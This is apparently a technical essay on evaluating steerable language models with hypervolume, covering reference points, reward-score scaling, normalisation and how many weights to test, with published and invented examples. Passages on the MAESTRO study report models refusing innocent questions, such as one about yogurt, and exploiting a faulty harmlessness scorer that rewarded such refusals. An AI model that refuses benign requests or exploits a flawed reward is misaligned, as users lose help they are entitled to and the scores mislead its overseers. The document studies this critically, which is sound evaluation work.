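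With three objectives the region splits into eight pieces instead of four. If the best scores are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $P_{12}$, $P_{13}$ and $P_{23}$ are the areas the set dominates when an evaluator ignores one objective at a time, the hypervolume from $(-t,-t,-t)$ is

$$t^3 + t^2(a+b+c) + t\,(P_{12}+P_{13}+P_{23}) + \mathrm{HV}(0,0,0).$$

The best single scores again dominate the comparison when $t$ is large, followed by the trade-offs between pairs. The full three-way trade-off comes last.

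Zero is a neutral choice for some scores that cannot fall below it. Jafari and colleagues use the zero vector throughout, and their objectives include two such scores, a sentiment classifier's output and BLEU (a measure of word overlap with a reference translation). For reward models, zero is often arbitrary. Developers commonly train them on pairs of answers using only the difference between the two scores, so adding 4 to every score would not change which answer the model prefers in any pair. Two reward models that agree on every comparison of answers could therefore produce different winners if the reference point stays at (0,0). For example, adding 4 to all of A's and B's scores has the same effect as moving the point to (−4,−4), and A would then win by 142 to 141.5.

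### Raising the point to a base model's scores

An evaluator can instead set the reference point to the scores of a strong existing model, such as the model from which training started. This choice is appealing because it counts only improvements, and nobody needs a steerable model that is worse than the one they already have.

Suppose the reference point is the score of an invented base model, (5,5). Model B's vectors all lie above it on both objectives, and B's hypervolume is 6.5. Model A's hypervolume falls to 1, the area of the unit square between (5,5) and its middle vector, (6,6). Its other four vectors each score below 5 on one objective, so they add nothing. Moving the reference point from (0,0) to (5,5) therefore raises the ratio of B's hypervolume to A's from 1.14 to 6.5.

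The figure of 1 is fair to Model A if 5 is the lowest score users would accept on both objectives, because A then has only one usable setting. But a steerable model is supposed to give up some of one objective when the user asks for more of the other. A user who puts all the weight on harmlessness wants the setting where Model A scores 9 on it, and has said that helpfulness doesn't matter. With the base model as the reference point, that setting adds nothing to the hypervolume, and neither does any other setting that scores below the base model on either objective.

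Raising the reference point further favours models that don't respond to weights. For a point $(r,r)$ between (1,1) and (6,6), B's lead over C is $5.25 - r$. Above (5.25, 5.25), Model C has the largest hypervolume of the three, even though it scores (7.5, 7.5) whatever the weights. The stronger the base model, the more a comparison of this kind depends on which model has the single best balanced answer.

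### When the compared models set the point

Many evaluators derive the reference point from the results instead of choosing it by hand. A common rule takes the lowest score that any compared model got on each objective and subtracts a margin, such as a tenth of the range from lowest to highest. This rule adapts to the reward models' scale, and the margin prevents the ties that weaken Pareto-compliance. However, the reference point then depends on which models are compared.

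When only Models A and B are compared, scores on each objective run from 1 to 9, so the range is 8. A margin of 10% of the range is 0.8, which puts the reference point at (0.2, 0.2). Model B then has the larger hypervolume, 58.34 to Model A's 50.44.

If we add a third model whose training failed and which scores (−5, −5) at every weight, the range on each objective becomes 14, the margin 1.4 and the reference point (−6.4, −6.4). A then has the larger hypervolume, 210.16 to 204.86. Including the failed model reverses the order of the other two, even though its own hypervolume is only 1.96 and no one would consider using it.

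A third model reverses the order of the other two if it scores below about −2.6 on both objectives. A third model with ordinary helpfulness but a harmlessness score of −6.2 does the same, because only the sum of the reference point's two coordinates matters. A very good third model also moves the reference point, because the margin grows with the range, but the effect is small unless its scores are extraordinary.

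When the reference point is computed from the pool of methods being compared, adding one method can change the ranking of the others, even if everyone acts in good faith. For example, a reviewer may ask for another baseline, and if it trains badly, the recalculated hypervolumes change for every method in the table. Hypervolumes from two papers also can't be compared, even if the tasks and reward models match, because each pool of methods has its own reference point.

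Min-max normalisation can hide this dependence. It rescales each objective so that its lowest pooled score is 0 and its highest is 1, so a reference point of (0,0) is the pool minimum with no margin.

### What papers on language models report

Papers on language models choose the reference point in widely different ways, and several don't give enough information to recover it. The two papers most relevant to steering, *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), both define hypervolume with a reference point $z$ but give no value for it. *PARM* trains a small model to steer an unchanged large language model by adjusting the probability of each next token according to the user's weights. *UniARM* uses the same approach but changes how those weights enter the small model.

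| Source | Year | Use of hypervolume | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues (Panacea) | 2024 | Comparing steerable models | A fixed point that every solution dominates, without coordinates |
| Mukherjee and colleagues (HaM) | 2024 | Training signal | (0,0), on scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 2024 | Training signal | Zero on every objective |
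| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Comparing steerable models | Not stated |
| Xie and colleagues | 2026 | Comparing steerable models | Not stated |
| Lee and colleagues | 2026 | Comparing steerable models | Lowest score of any method on each objective, minus a tenth of the range |

None of the six papers uses a base model's scores as the reference point. The two that explicitly set it to zero use hypervolume for training, where the reference point affects what the model learns. Of the four that use hypervolume to compare steerable models, only Lee and colleagues state a rule for choosing the point that a reader could apply.

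The missing coordinates cause trouble as soon as a second group repeats a test. Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both steer the same 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7B, on the same dataset of risky questions, score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness with the same two reward models, and test the same eleven weight vectors. Their hypervolumes for the methods they share are close but not equal:

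| Method | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soup | 69.79 | 68.54 | −1.8% |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | 89.96 | 88.73 | −1.4% |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 | −1.7% |
| PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 | −3.9% |
| UniARM | – | 129.16 | – |

GenARM trains a separate small guiding model for each objective. The agreement suggests that both groups used the same reference point or nearly the same one. But they allowed answers of different lengths, up to 1,024 tokens in the earlier paper and 512 in the later one, and each group trained its own copies of the models, so the figures aren't enough to tell how much of the change comes from the reference point and how much from the models.

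Xie and colleagues report a headline gain of 18.5% over PARM in their own run, and Lin and colleagues report 14.1% over GenARM. Both percentages would change with a different $z$, so they can't be compared with gains in any other paper. The order of the methods may well stay the same, since the gaps are large compared with the changes in the table.

### The MAESTRO comparison

The October 2026 study by Lee and colleagues is the most fully described of these comparisons. Their method, MAESTRO, is the one that writes the weights into the prompt and concentrates training on the weight vectors the model currently performs worst on.

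The experiments use three datasets. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails contain questions to an assistant, and the answers get scores for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. Reddit TL;DR contains posts to summarise, and the objectives are summary quality and faithfulness to the post. The reward models are small. Harmlessness, helpfulness and summary quality each have a model based on GPT-2, while humor and faithfulness use the raw outputs of classifiers. Every method starts from Llama 2 7B and produces answers of at most 128 tokens.

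Lee and colleagues compare MAESTRO with five other methods:

- MORLHF, which trains a separate model by reinforcement learning for each weight vector;
- Rewarded Soup;
- Bone Soups, which also averages specialised models but trains each of them on a mixture of the objectives, here 0.7 on one and 0.3 on the other;
- Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which fine-tunes one model on examples whose prompts state target reward values;
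- Panacea, which they had to rebuild because it came with no code they could run.

They left out one step of Bone Soups because its released code tuned that step on data overlapping with the training set. A sixth method, MO-ODPO, gave almost the same scores at every weight in their set-up, and they report it separately.

For two objectives, the evaluation uses eleven weight vectors, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For three, it uses thirteen, covering the corners, edges and interior of the range of possible weights. The main runs use five random seeds. When the existing answers are re-scored with reward models that no method used in training, MAESTRO stays ahead and RiC falls far behind.

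The hypervolumes below are averages over the five seeds. The first two columns come from BeaverTails. Each column has its own reference point, so hypervolumes are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humor–helpful | Summary–faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soup | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
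| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

On summarisation, MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.111 across seeds, so the two are effectively tied. Lee and colleagues point out that the summary and faithfulness scores barely conflict, so there is little trade-off for any method to trace.

A different reference point might change the other two columns. For each method, Lee and colleagues report the weighted sum of scores at the weights it serves worst, and how much higher that sum is at the weights it serves best. Adding the two gives the sum at the best-served weights, which on harmless–helpful is about 1.92 for MAESTRO and 2.41 for Bone Soups. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of its two scores, so Bone Soups reaches at least 2.41 on one objective at some setting. MAESTRO reaches at most 1.92 at either of its end settings. Bone Soups therefore probably extends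 further along at least one axis, as Model A does, while MAESTRO is stronger elsewhere.

If the two methods were equal on the other axis, the difference of 0.49 would cancel MAESTRO's lead of 1.115 once the reference point moved about 2.3 units lower on that axis. That is a large shift, since a square with MAESTRO's hypervolume has sides of only 3.25. On humor–helpful, the same estimate gives 6.5 units. These estimates are rough because they use averages, and if MAESTRO extends further on the other axis, its lead might not shrink at all. Still, they suggest that a small change in the margin would not reverse the two larger leads. One very poor baseline in the pool might move the reference point far enough to threaten the first of them.

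Lee and colleagues take the minimum over "all methods" as the reference point, but their hypervolume table omits MORLHF and MO-ODPO. A reader who wants to reproduce the point needs to know whether the minimum includes those two. Reporting the point's coordinates, two numbers per task, would remove the ambiguity.

### Published advice and its limits

Most theory on the reference point concerns the narrower problem of where to place a fixed number of points on one known front. The question is when the set with the largest hypervolume includes the front's two end points. Auger and colleagues give the detailed conditions, and a short argument shows where they come from.

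Consider the most harmless point on the front. Let $R$ be its distance from the reference point in helpfulness, $\Delta$ its lead in harmlessness over the next point, and $g$ the amount of harmlessness the front loses there per unit of helpfulness. Sliding the point a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ towards helpfulness adds a strip of area $\varepsilon\Delta$ on its right and removes one of area $g\varepsilon R$ from its top. The end point is worth keeping only if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

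$$R \ge \frac{\Delta}{g}.$$

On a straight front that falls at 45 degrees, with evenly spaced points, $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbours and $g$ is 1, so the reference point has to be at least one gap below the worst score on each axis. On an invented front where the two scores sum to 12, five evenly spaced points from (2,10) to (10,2) have a gap of 2, so the reference point has to be at (0,0) or lower. If it is at (2,2) instead, those five points have a hypervolume of 24, but five evenly spaced points from (3.33, 8.67) to (8.67, 3.33) have 26.67. A reference point too close to the scores therefore gives a model a higher hypervolume for covering less of the front.

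In *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation for Fair Performance Comparison* (2018), Ishibuchi and colleagues argue that the usual choice, a point slightly worse than the worst scores on the front, is not always appropriate. They instead choose the reference point so that evenly spread points on a straight front contribute about equally to the hypervolume. With two objectives and $n$ points, this places the reference point below the worst score on each objective by that objective's range divided by $n - 1$. This distance equals the gap between neighboring points, so the end points contribute as much as the points between them.

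The rule gives a margin of 25% of the range for five weights and 10% for eleven. Lee and colleagues adopted a 10% margin for numerical stability, and it happens to match the rule for their two-objective tests. For thirteen weights on three objectives, the rule gives a quarter to a third of the range, so their margin there is somewhat small.

For Models A and B the rule gives (−1,−1), and B has the larger hypervolume, 78.5 to 73. But the ranking still depends on which models are in the pool. With the failed model at (−5,−5) included, the range is 14 and the margin 3.5, so the reference point moves to (−8.5,−8.5) and A now leads, 279.25 to 269.75.

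On a test problem with a known Pareto front, evaluators can read the range off the front, so the range doesn't depend on which algorithms they compare. The front of a language model is unknown, so evaluators have to take the range from the models under test or guess it.

Friedrich and colleagues study how the reference point affects the best placement, but they first consider only sets that contain both ends of the front. For such sets, the best placement doesn't depend on the point. Sets with the same ends have the same $a$ and $b$ in the shift formula, so lowering the point adds the same area to all of them and doesn't change their order. On two-objective problems where every good algorithm finds the ends, an evaluator can therefore choose any sufficiently low point. This doesn't apply to steerable models such as A and B, which have different ends, so the choice of point matters however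 low it is.

Friedrich and colleagues also assume that the front is neither flat nor vertical at its ends. If it is flat at the harmless end, $g$ is zero and no finite reference point keeps that end in the best set. Language models can plausibly produce such fronts. Lee and colleagues found that, with most of the weight on harmlessness, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused even a question about the health benefits of yogurt. Answering it would raise helpfulness with little or no real loss of harmlessness, as happens at a flat end.

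Friedrich and colleagues favour the approximation ratio, which needs no reference point. It is the smallest factor by which an evaluator must multiply a set's scores to cover every point of the front. In their example the front runs straight from (1,2) to (2,1), and the points (1,2), (1.6,1.4) and (2,1) have a ratio of 1.25, because (1.25,1.75) is the point on the front they cover worst. The ratio means the same thing on any front and for any number of points. But it requires the true front and scores with a meaningful zero, since multiplying scores by a factor makes no sense if the zero is arbitrary. A tester using reward-model scores has neither, so still has to choose a reference point and disclose it.

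### A procedure for testers

Testers should fix the reference point before seeing the results. If a score has a natural minimum, as a probability does, that minimum is the obvious choice. For reward models, a tester can score a small set of deliberately bad answers on prompts outside the test set. Refusals of ordinary questions can supply the reference value for helpfulness, and detailed answers to dangerous requests can supply it for harmlessness. These values don't depend on the models being compared, so adding or dropping a baseline later doesn't change them. If a tested model scores below the reference point, the tester should report which settings did so and keep the point where it is, because moving it would make it depend on the models being compared.

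A base model's scores are a reasonable second reference point when users would reject anything worse than the base model. Hypervolumes computed from this point should be reported alongside those from the low point, because the two measure different things about the same models.

Papers should publish the reference point's coordinates in the reward models' own units, together with the score vectors. For eleven weights and two objectives, the vectors contain 22 numbers per model. If space is short, a paper can replace them with three numbers per model: the hypervolume, the best helpfulness score and the best harmlessness score. Readers can then use the shift formula to calculate the hypervolume from any lower reference point. With three objectives, they need seven numbers per model: the hypervolume, the three best scores and the area for each of the three pairs of objectives.

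The next step is to plot the ranking over a range of reference points, from the lowest scores anyone would take seriously to the highest scores someone might require as a minimum. Raw hypervolumes all rise steeply as the reference point is lowered, so it is better to plot each model's lead over one chosen model. For two objectives, a map is better still, with the reference point's coordinates as axes and colours showing which model wins at each point. For the invented models, the border between A and B is the straight line where the coordinates sum to −7.5. Along the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal, A wins below −3.75, B wins from −3.75 to 5.25, and C wins from 5.25 to 7.5. Above 7.5, all three have a hypervolume of zero.

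If one model has the larger hypervolume across the whole plausible range of reference points, the tester can report a winner with some confidence. If the winner changes within that range, the point where it changes is also worth reporting. For Models A and B, a tester who fixed the reference point at (0,0) would report that B has the larger hypervolume, that A overtakes it when the reference point is below (−3.75,−3.75), and that A's advantage there comes from its two end settings.

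## Putting reward scores on comparable scales

The coordinates of a reference point and the widths and heights that hypervolume multiplies are all measured in scores. Some scores can be interpreted on their own. Accuracy runs from 0, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. A language model's loss on sample text has no upper limit, but its minimum is 0, which the model reaches if it predicts every token with certainty. A reward model's score of 7 can't be interpreted this way, so a tester who compares steerable models needs to know which conclusions would still hold if the scores were rescaled.

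### What a reward score measures

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that a judge preferred. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and predicts that a judge will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. A two-point lead raises that to 88%, and a four-point lead to 98%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a reward model's zero is arbitrary, and an answer that scores 8 isn't twice as good as one that scores 4. The scores also have no upper or lower limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

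The difference between two reward scores reflects the odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other, but the scale depends on the judges and answer pairs used to fit the model. A well-fitted reward model gives answers similar helpfulness scores if judges often disagree about which is more helpful, whereas harmlessness scores can be far apart if judges almost always agree about which is more harmless. A point of harmlessness is therefore not equivalent to a fixed number of helpfulness points, even when both scores come from the same kind of model.

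The scale can also vary within a single reward model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that the training formula compares only answers to the same prompt, so rewards for different prompts need not share a scale. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens a reward model trained on questions from many domains to a single rating system covering chess, Go and poker.

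This drift does not always matter when scores are averaged over prompts. If the reward model adds an arbitrary constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$, and all the compared models answer the same prompts, each model's average shifts by the mean of $c(x)$ and the differences between models stay the same. If the models answer different prompts, their averages aren't comparable. An arbitrary scaling factor for each prompt does not cancel. For example, a model that wins by 1 point on nine prompts but loses by 10 points on a tenth, where scores happen to be more spread out, has the lower average.

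### Stretching and shifting an axis

A uniform stretch or shift of an axis leaves the hypervolume ranking alone, as long as the reference point moves with the scores. Let every score $r_j$ on objective $j$ become $a_j r_j + b_j$, with $a_j > 0$, and change the reference point in the same way. A box side that ran from the reference point $z_j$ to the score $s_j$ now has length

$$(a_j s_j + b_j) - (a_j z_j + b_j) = a_j (s_j - z_j).$$

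The shift $b_j$ cancels, and the whole region, including overlaps, stretches by $a_j$ along that axis. Every model's hypervolume is therefore multiplied by $a_1 a_2 \cdots a_m$, which preserves the order of the models and the ratios between their hypervolumes. If a tester multiplies every harmlessness score by 10, the hypervolumes measured from (0,0) go from 54 to 540 for the invented Model A, from 61.5 to 615 for Model B and from 56.25 to 562.5 for Model C, so B still leads A by 14%.

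Some sources seem to warn of the opposite. *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) calls hypervolume extremely sensitive to poor scaling, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that the choice of normalisation can change the result a lot. These warnings can also be right, because evaluators often fix the reference point at a round number and leave it there when the scores are rescaled. With the point at (−5,−5), A leads B by 169 to 166.5. Multiplying harmlessness by 10 without moving the point puts B ahead by 1,080 to 1,060.

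*Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes hypervolume as assuming that a linear change in one objective is equivalent to a linear change in another. The proof also shows that the exchange rate between objectives does not affect the ranking, so nobody has to decide how many points of harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth. The remaining value judgement is that equal gains within each objective count equally. Over the same width, a rise from 1 to 2 adds as much area as a rise from 8 to 9.

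Spacing and sparsity, which describe the gaps between neighbouring points, lack this invariance. Suppose the distance between two points is the sum of their gaps on the two objectives. Each of Model A's points is then 4 away from its nearest neighbour, so its spacing is 0, the same as Model B's. If the harmlessness scores are multiplied by ten, A's nearest-neighbour distances become 13, 13, 22, 22 and 31, and its spacing rises to 7.53. B's spacing stays at 0 because its steps are all the same, so B now beats A on spacing even though neither model's answers have changed.

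Model A's sparsity goes from 9 to 454.5 under the same change, and Model B's from 0.5 to 25.25. B's is still 18 times lower, but only because A and B happen to have the same gaps on both axes. Two more invented models, D and E, show a reversal:

- D scores (0,8), (3,7), (6,6), (9,5) and (12,4), so each step changes helpfulness by 3 and harmlessness by 1.
- E scores (2,10), (4,8), (6,6), (8,4) and (10,2), so each step changes both by 2.

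D's sparsity is 9 + 1 = 10 and E's is 4 + 4 = 8, so E is denser. If harmlessness is multiplied by 10, D's sparsity becomes 9 + 100 = 109 and E's becomes 4 + 400 = 404, so D is denser. De las Heras Molins and colleagues list this sensitivity to scale among the weaknesses of sparsity.

Scale also changes the effect of a user's weights. A user who puts 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness does best with Model A's (8,4) or (9,1), which both have a weighted sum of 7. After the stretch, the best of A's five vectors for the same user is (1,90), the least helpful one, with a weighted sum of 23.25. Training on a weighted sum of raw scores therefore gives the objective with the widest range of scores more influence than its weight suggests. Lee and colleagues make this point about MO-ODPO, which uses the weighted sum to label the better of two sampled answers. Unless the rewards share a scale,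 the reward that varies most determines the label, so MO-ODPO first rescales each reward to roughly 0 to 1.

Objectives measured in the same physical unit can still have different scales. Lin, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Pareto Set Learning for Neural Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, train one model to plan delivery routes for any weighting of two distances, the total length of all routes and the length of the longest. The total is naturally larger. Their single model beat about a hundred separately trained ones on this task, and they suggest the unequal scales could be the reason.

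### Uneven changes of scale

The invariance no longer holds when a change affects different parts of an axis differently. Suppose a second pair of reward models orders the invented scores the same way as the first, but adds 10 to every score above 8.5. Model A's end settings become (1,19) and (19,1), and its hypervolume measured from (0,0) rises from 54 to 74. Model B has no score above 8.5, so its hypervolume stays at 61.5 and Model A now ranks above it.

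Every dominance relation stays the same, because dominance depends only on which of two scores is higher. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) states the general rule that an increasing transformation of an objective preserves ranks and therefore the Pareto set. The usual test of a reward model also wouldn't distinguish the two scorers if it counts only how often the preferred answer gets the higher score.

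When a reward model saturates, further improvement stops raising its score, which compresses the top of its scale. If both reward models top out at 7.5, Model A's hypervolume from (0,0) falls to 48 and Model B's to 55.5. Model C never scored above 7.5, so its hypervolume stays at 56.25 and it moves into first place, because the capped scores leave out the other two models' advantage above 7.5.

A classifier's output can be scored as a logit or as a probability. For humor and faithfulness, Lee and colleagues use the logit, the raw number from which the classifier computes a probability. In the simplest case, with one logit $z$, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit can take any value, while the probability flattens out near 0 and 1. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. A model that makes already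 humorous answers more emphatically humorous therefore gains a lot in logits but almost nothing in probability.

The choice of scale matters more when scores are averaged. Suppose one model's answers to two prompts both have a logit of 2, and another model's have logits of 6 and −1. The second model has the higher average logit, 2.5 to 2, but the first has the higher average probability, 88% to 63%. A nonlinear transformation of individual scores can therefore change whether one model's averages dominate another's, so coverage, which counts dominated points, is unaffected only if the tester transforms the averages instead. Stretching or shifting all scores uniformly avoids this problem because the average of the changed scores equals the changed average.

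The 2019 work on the Kalai–Smorodinski solution (a rule from bargaining theory for picking one point on the front) adds that, in a less cooperative setting, players might use such transformations to influence which point is chosen. A developer who picks between logits and probabilities after seeing both sets of results can influence the outcome in the same way, and fixing the choice in advance prevents this.

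### Normalising the scores

Min-max normalisation, which rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1, is the most familiar remedy. *APEX* (2026), a study of vision-language generation, applies range normalisation to make its objectives comparable before computing hypervolume. By the proof above, this step can't change a hypervolume ranking if the reference point is rescaled by the same formula.

The bounds usually come from the compared models, though, so adding a model can reverse the ranking of two others, just as it can with a pooled reference point. Adding the failed model, which scores (−5,−5) at every weight, raises the normalised hypervolumes of A and B, measured from (0,0), from 0.58 and 0.73 to 0.86 and 0.85, which puts A ahead of B.

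Sparsity rankings can also change with the scaling. Models D and E together span 12 points of helpfulness and 8 of harmlessness. E is denser on the raw scores, but after min-max normalisation D is denser, with a sparsity of 0.078 against E's 0.090. Adding a third model with a harmlessness score of −2 widens the harmlessness range to 12 and makes E denser again, with 0.056 against D's 0.069.

A tester can avoid this by fixing the bounds beforehand. The deliberately bad answers that set a reference point can also set the lower bound, and carefully written good answers can set the upper bound. Some models will then score below 0 or above 1. The tester should leave those scores as they are, because clipping them to the bounds would create the same saturation that put Model C in first place.

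Another option is to express each score as the number of standard deviations it lies from the base model's average. Suppose the base model averages 5 on both objectives, with a standard deviation of 2 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness. Model B's (6,8) becomes (0.5, 6), so it is half a standard deviation more helpful than the base model and six standard deviations more harmless. The unit is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the compared models. But if the base model answers every risky question in much the same way, its harmlessness scores vary little, which inflates that axis and increases the share of any sparsity figure that comes from harmlessness. *Multi-objective Bayesian optimization for Likelihood-Free inference in sequential sampling models* (2024) scales its objectives by a related measure of spread, the mean absolute deviation, and finds that the best scaling differs from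 one example to the next.

The spread should be calculated from several base-model answers to each prompt, measured around that prompt's average. Otherwise, the arbitrary per-prompt constants $c(x)$ would count as spread. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, similarly standardises rewards within a group of answers to one prompt during training. An evaluator can't standardise each model's rewards separately in this way, because every model's average would become zero.

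Ranking goes further and discards the distances between scores. The tester pools the scores on an objective and replaces each with its position in the order, so any increasing change of scale leaves the result unchanged. But a tiny gap between neighbouring scores then counts the same as a huge one, and ranks still depend on the pool. Suppose a tester ranks the ten average scores of Models A and B on each objective, counting how many other scores lie below each one and treating a tie as half. The hypervolumes of the ranks, measured from (0,0), are 16.25 for A and 40.5 for B. Suppose the pool also includes two failed models with five settings each, all scoring below A and B on both objectives. Each added setting raises every rank of A and B by one, however low it scores, and with all ten added A wins by 296.25 to 290.5.

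Lee and colleagues use a softened rank during training. To choose which weight vectors need more training, MAESTRO compares each answer's reward with the seven others in a small batch, using a smooth curve instead of a yes-or-no comparison. They also trained a version with min-max normalisation instead, and the two fronts were close on both BeaverTails pairs. The rank's advantage there was that it did not require knowing each reward's range in advance. This result provides little evidence about scale in evaluation, because the policy still trained on the raw weighted sum.

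A win rate is the share of prompts on which a model's answer outscores the base model's answer to the same prompt. It doesn't change if the scores go through any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt, so it avoids the chess-and-poker problem. The model that won nine prompts by 1 point and lost the tenth by 10 has a win rate of 90%. Win rates are naturally bounded between 0% and 100%, with a midpoint of 50% where the model is level with the base.

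Win rates also saturate as the score gap grows. If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly and every prompt had the same gap, a model 3 points ahead of the base would win 95% of the time and a model 4 points ahead would win 98%. Against an invented base model at (5,5), the invented models' hypervolumes in win rates, measured from (0,0), are 0.89 for B, 0.85 for C and 0.65 for A. Raw scores gave the same order, but B's lead over A has grown from 14% to 36%, because A's scores of 9 give win rates only slightly higher than B's scores of 8.

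| Method | Source of the scale | Can a newly added model change it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max over compared models | Lowest and highest pooled scores | Yes | One failed model can reverse a ranking |
| Fixed bounds | Answers chosen beforehand | No | Scores can fall outside the bounds |
| Base-model standard deviation | Spread of the base model's answers | No | A uniform base model inflates an axis |
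| Ranks | Order of the pooled scores | Yes | Discards the size of gaps |
| Win rate against the base model | Share of prompts won | No | Flattens near 0% and 100% |

For hypervolume, fixed bounds are usually enough, since they only need to keep the reference point tied to the scores. For spacing and sparsity, the tester should explicitly choose how many units on one axis count as equal to one unit on the other, and report that choice with the results. If prompts come from very different domains, a win rate is a useful second measure, because no single prompt can dominate it.

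### Scoring the same answers with another reward model

Normalisation corrects the scale of one scorer, but two scorers for the same objective still score individual answers differently. Lee and colleagues showed how much this can matter by re-scoring every method's existing answers with new reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness.

MAESTRO's front stayed outermost on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, but the Rewards-in-Context front collapsed to well inside the fronts of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues conclude that Rewards-in-Context had fitted those particular reward models rather than the objectives behind them. It was already the weakest of the five tabulated methods on BeaverTails harmless–helpful, so the new evidence is how much further it fell.

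The exercise also exposed a fault in one of the original scorers. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness model used in training gives positive scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as the one about yogurt, while the new one gives them negative scores. Under the new scorers, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front gets worse on both axes. Part of the apparent trade-off came from a scoring error that every method had learned to exploit. Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test, because its prompts are genuinely harmful and refusing them is correct.

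A front measured with one scorer is evidence about the objective only as far as the scorer is accurate on the answers the models produce, and training pushes models towards answers that the scorer overrates. The MAESTRO result is encouraging because an ordering stayed the same when the scorer changed. But it used only one alternative scorer per objective, and two reward models can make the same errors if their training data came from similar judges.

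Changing the scorer before training can alter the front even more. Lee and colleagues replaced the summary-quality model in their Reddit task and kept the faithfulness scorer. MAESTRO then gave nearly identical summaries at every weight, and even separate models trained for each weight vector spread out only slightly. They attribute this to a lack of conflict between the objectives, but by their own count, the old and new summary scorers each rank a pair of summaries the same way as the faithfulness scorer about 44% of the time. A difference in scale could also explain the result. Both methods train on weighted sums of the raw scores, so a scorer whose outputs vary much more than the other's would determine the result at almost every weight.

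The agreement count, which is how often two scorers put a pair of answers in the same order, doesn't depend on scale, and testers can also use it to compare two scorers for the same objective. Chance agreement is 50%, and harmlessness and helpfulness agree only 26% of the time on BeaverTails, as expected for conflicting objectives. Two scorers meant to measure helpfulness should agree far more often than chance on the answers under test. If they don't, at least one is measuring something else.

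## Choosing how many weights, prompts and repeats to test

After fixing the scorers, the scale and the reference point, a tester still has to decide how many answers to generate and how to divide them among weight vectors, prompts and repeated runs. Testing too few weights understates hypervolume, mostly for models with a wide range, and testing too few prompts overstates it, mostly for models whose settings barely differ.

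### Adding weights

Adding a score vector to a solution set never lowers its hypervolume, because the new box either covers new area or lies inside the existing boxes. How much a new vector can add depends on the size of the gap it fills. Between two neighbouring vectors, the staircase edge misses a triangle whose area is half the product of their gaps on the two objectives. The four triangles total 7 units for the invented Model A but only 0.5 for Model B, whose neighbouring vectors are half a point apart on each objective.

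The table gives the hypervolumes measured from (0,0) as the number of evenly spaced weights grows. The rows for nine and seventeen weights assume that the new settings fall at even intervals along the straight lines between their neighbours.

| Weights tested | Model A | Model B | Model C | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 60 | 56.25 | 43 |
| 3 | 42 | 61 | 56.25 | 19 |
| 5 | 54 | 61.5 | 56.25 | 7.5 |
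| 9 | 57.5 | 61.75 | 56.25 | 4.25 |
| 17 | 59.25 | 61.88 | 56.25 | 2.63 |
| Neighbours joined by lines | 61 | 62 | 56.25 | 1 |

Testing three weights instead of five lowers Model A's indicator value by 12 units and Model B's by half a unit. Model C's value stays the same because the model gives the same scores whatever the weights. C ranks above A with five weights but below it with nine, though neither model has changed.

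All the compared models therefore need to be tested at the same weights. This is easy to get wrong, because adding a weight takes far more compute for some methods than for others. Lee and colleagues spent 101.94 GPU hours training eleven separate models for eleven weight vectors on BeaverTails. Their single model, MAESTRO, reads the weights from the prompt, so testing it at a hundred weights would need no further training. Comparing MAESTRO at a hundred weights with the separate models at eleven would favour MAESTRO even if its answers were no better. The finer sweep is still worth reporting separately, since fine control is one of the attractions of a single model.

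A tester can check whether a grid is fine enough, with little extra computation, by recomputing every hypervolume with every second weight left out (for eleven weights in steps of 0.1, that leaves six in steps of 0.2). If the order of the models changes, the grid was too coarse to support a ranking.

### Joining neighbouring points by straight lines

The last row of the table gives the limit that A and B approach when testers fill in the gaps along straight lines. B's lead there is 1 unit instead of 7.5, so most of its lead at five weights came from the coarse grid. The remaining lead also depends on the reference point. Lowering that point to (−1,−1), which the rule of Ishibuchi and colleagues gives for these two models, puts A ahead by 80 to 79. With the staircase, B led from the same point by 78.5 to 73.

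A tester may draw those lines only if a system can reach the points on them. It can reach every point on a line by choosing at random between the settings at the two ends. Suppose that for each prompt, a system picks Model A's setting at weight 0.25 or its setting at weight 0.5 with equal probability. Its average scores are then halfway between (4,8) and (6,6), at (5,7). Other probabilities give the other points on the line. Zhong and colleagues use this construction in the proof behind Panacea to show that the set of attainable average scores is convex.

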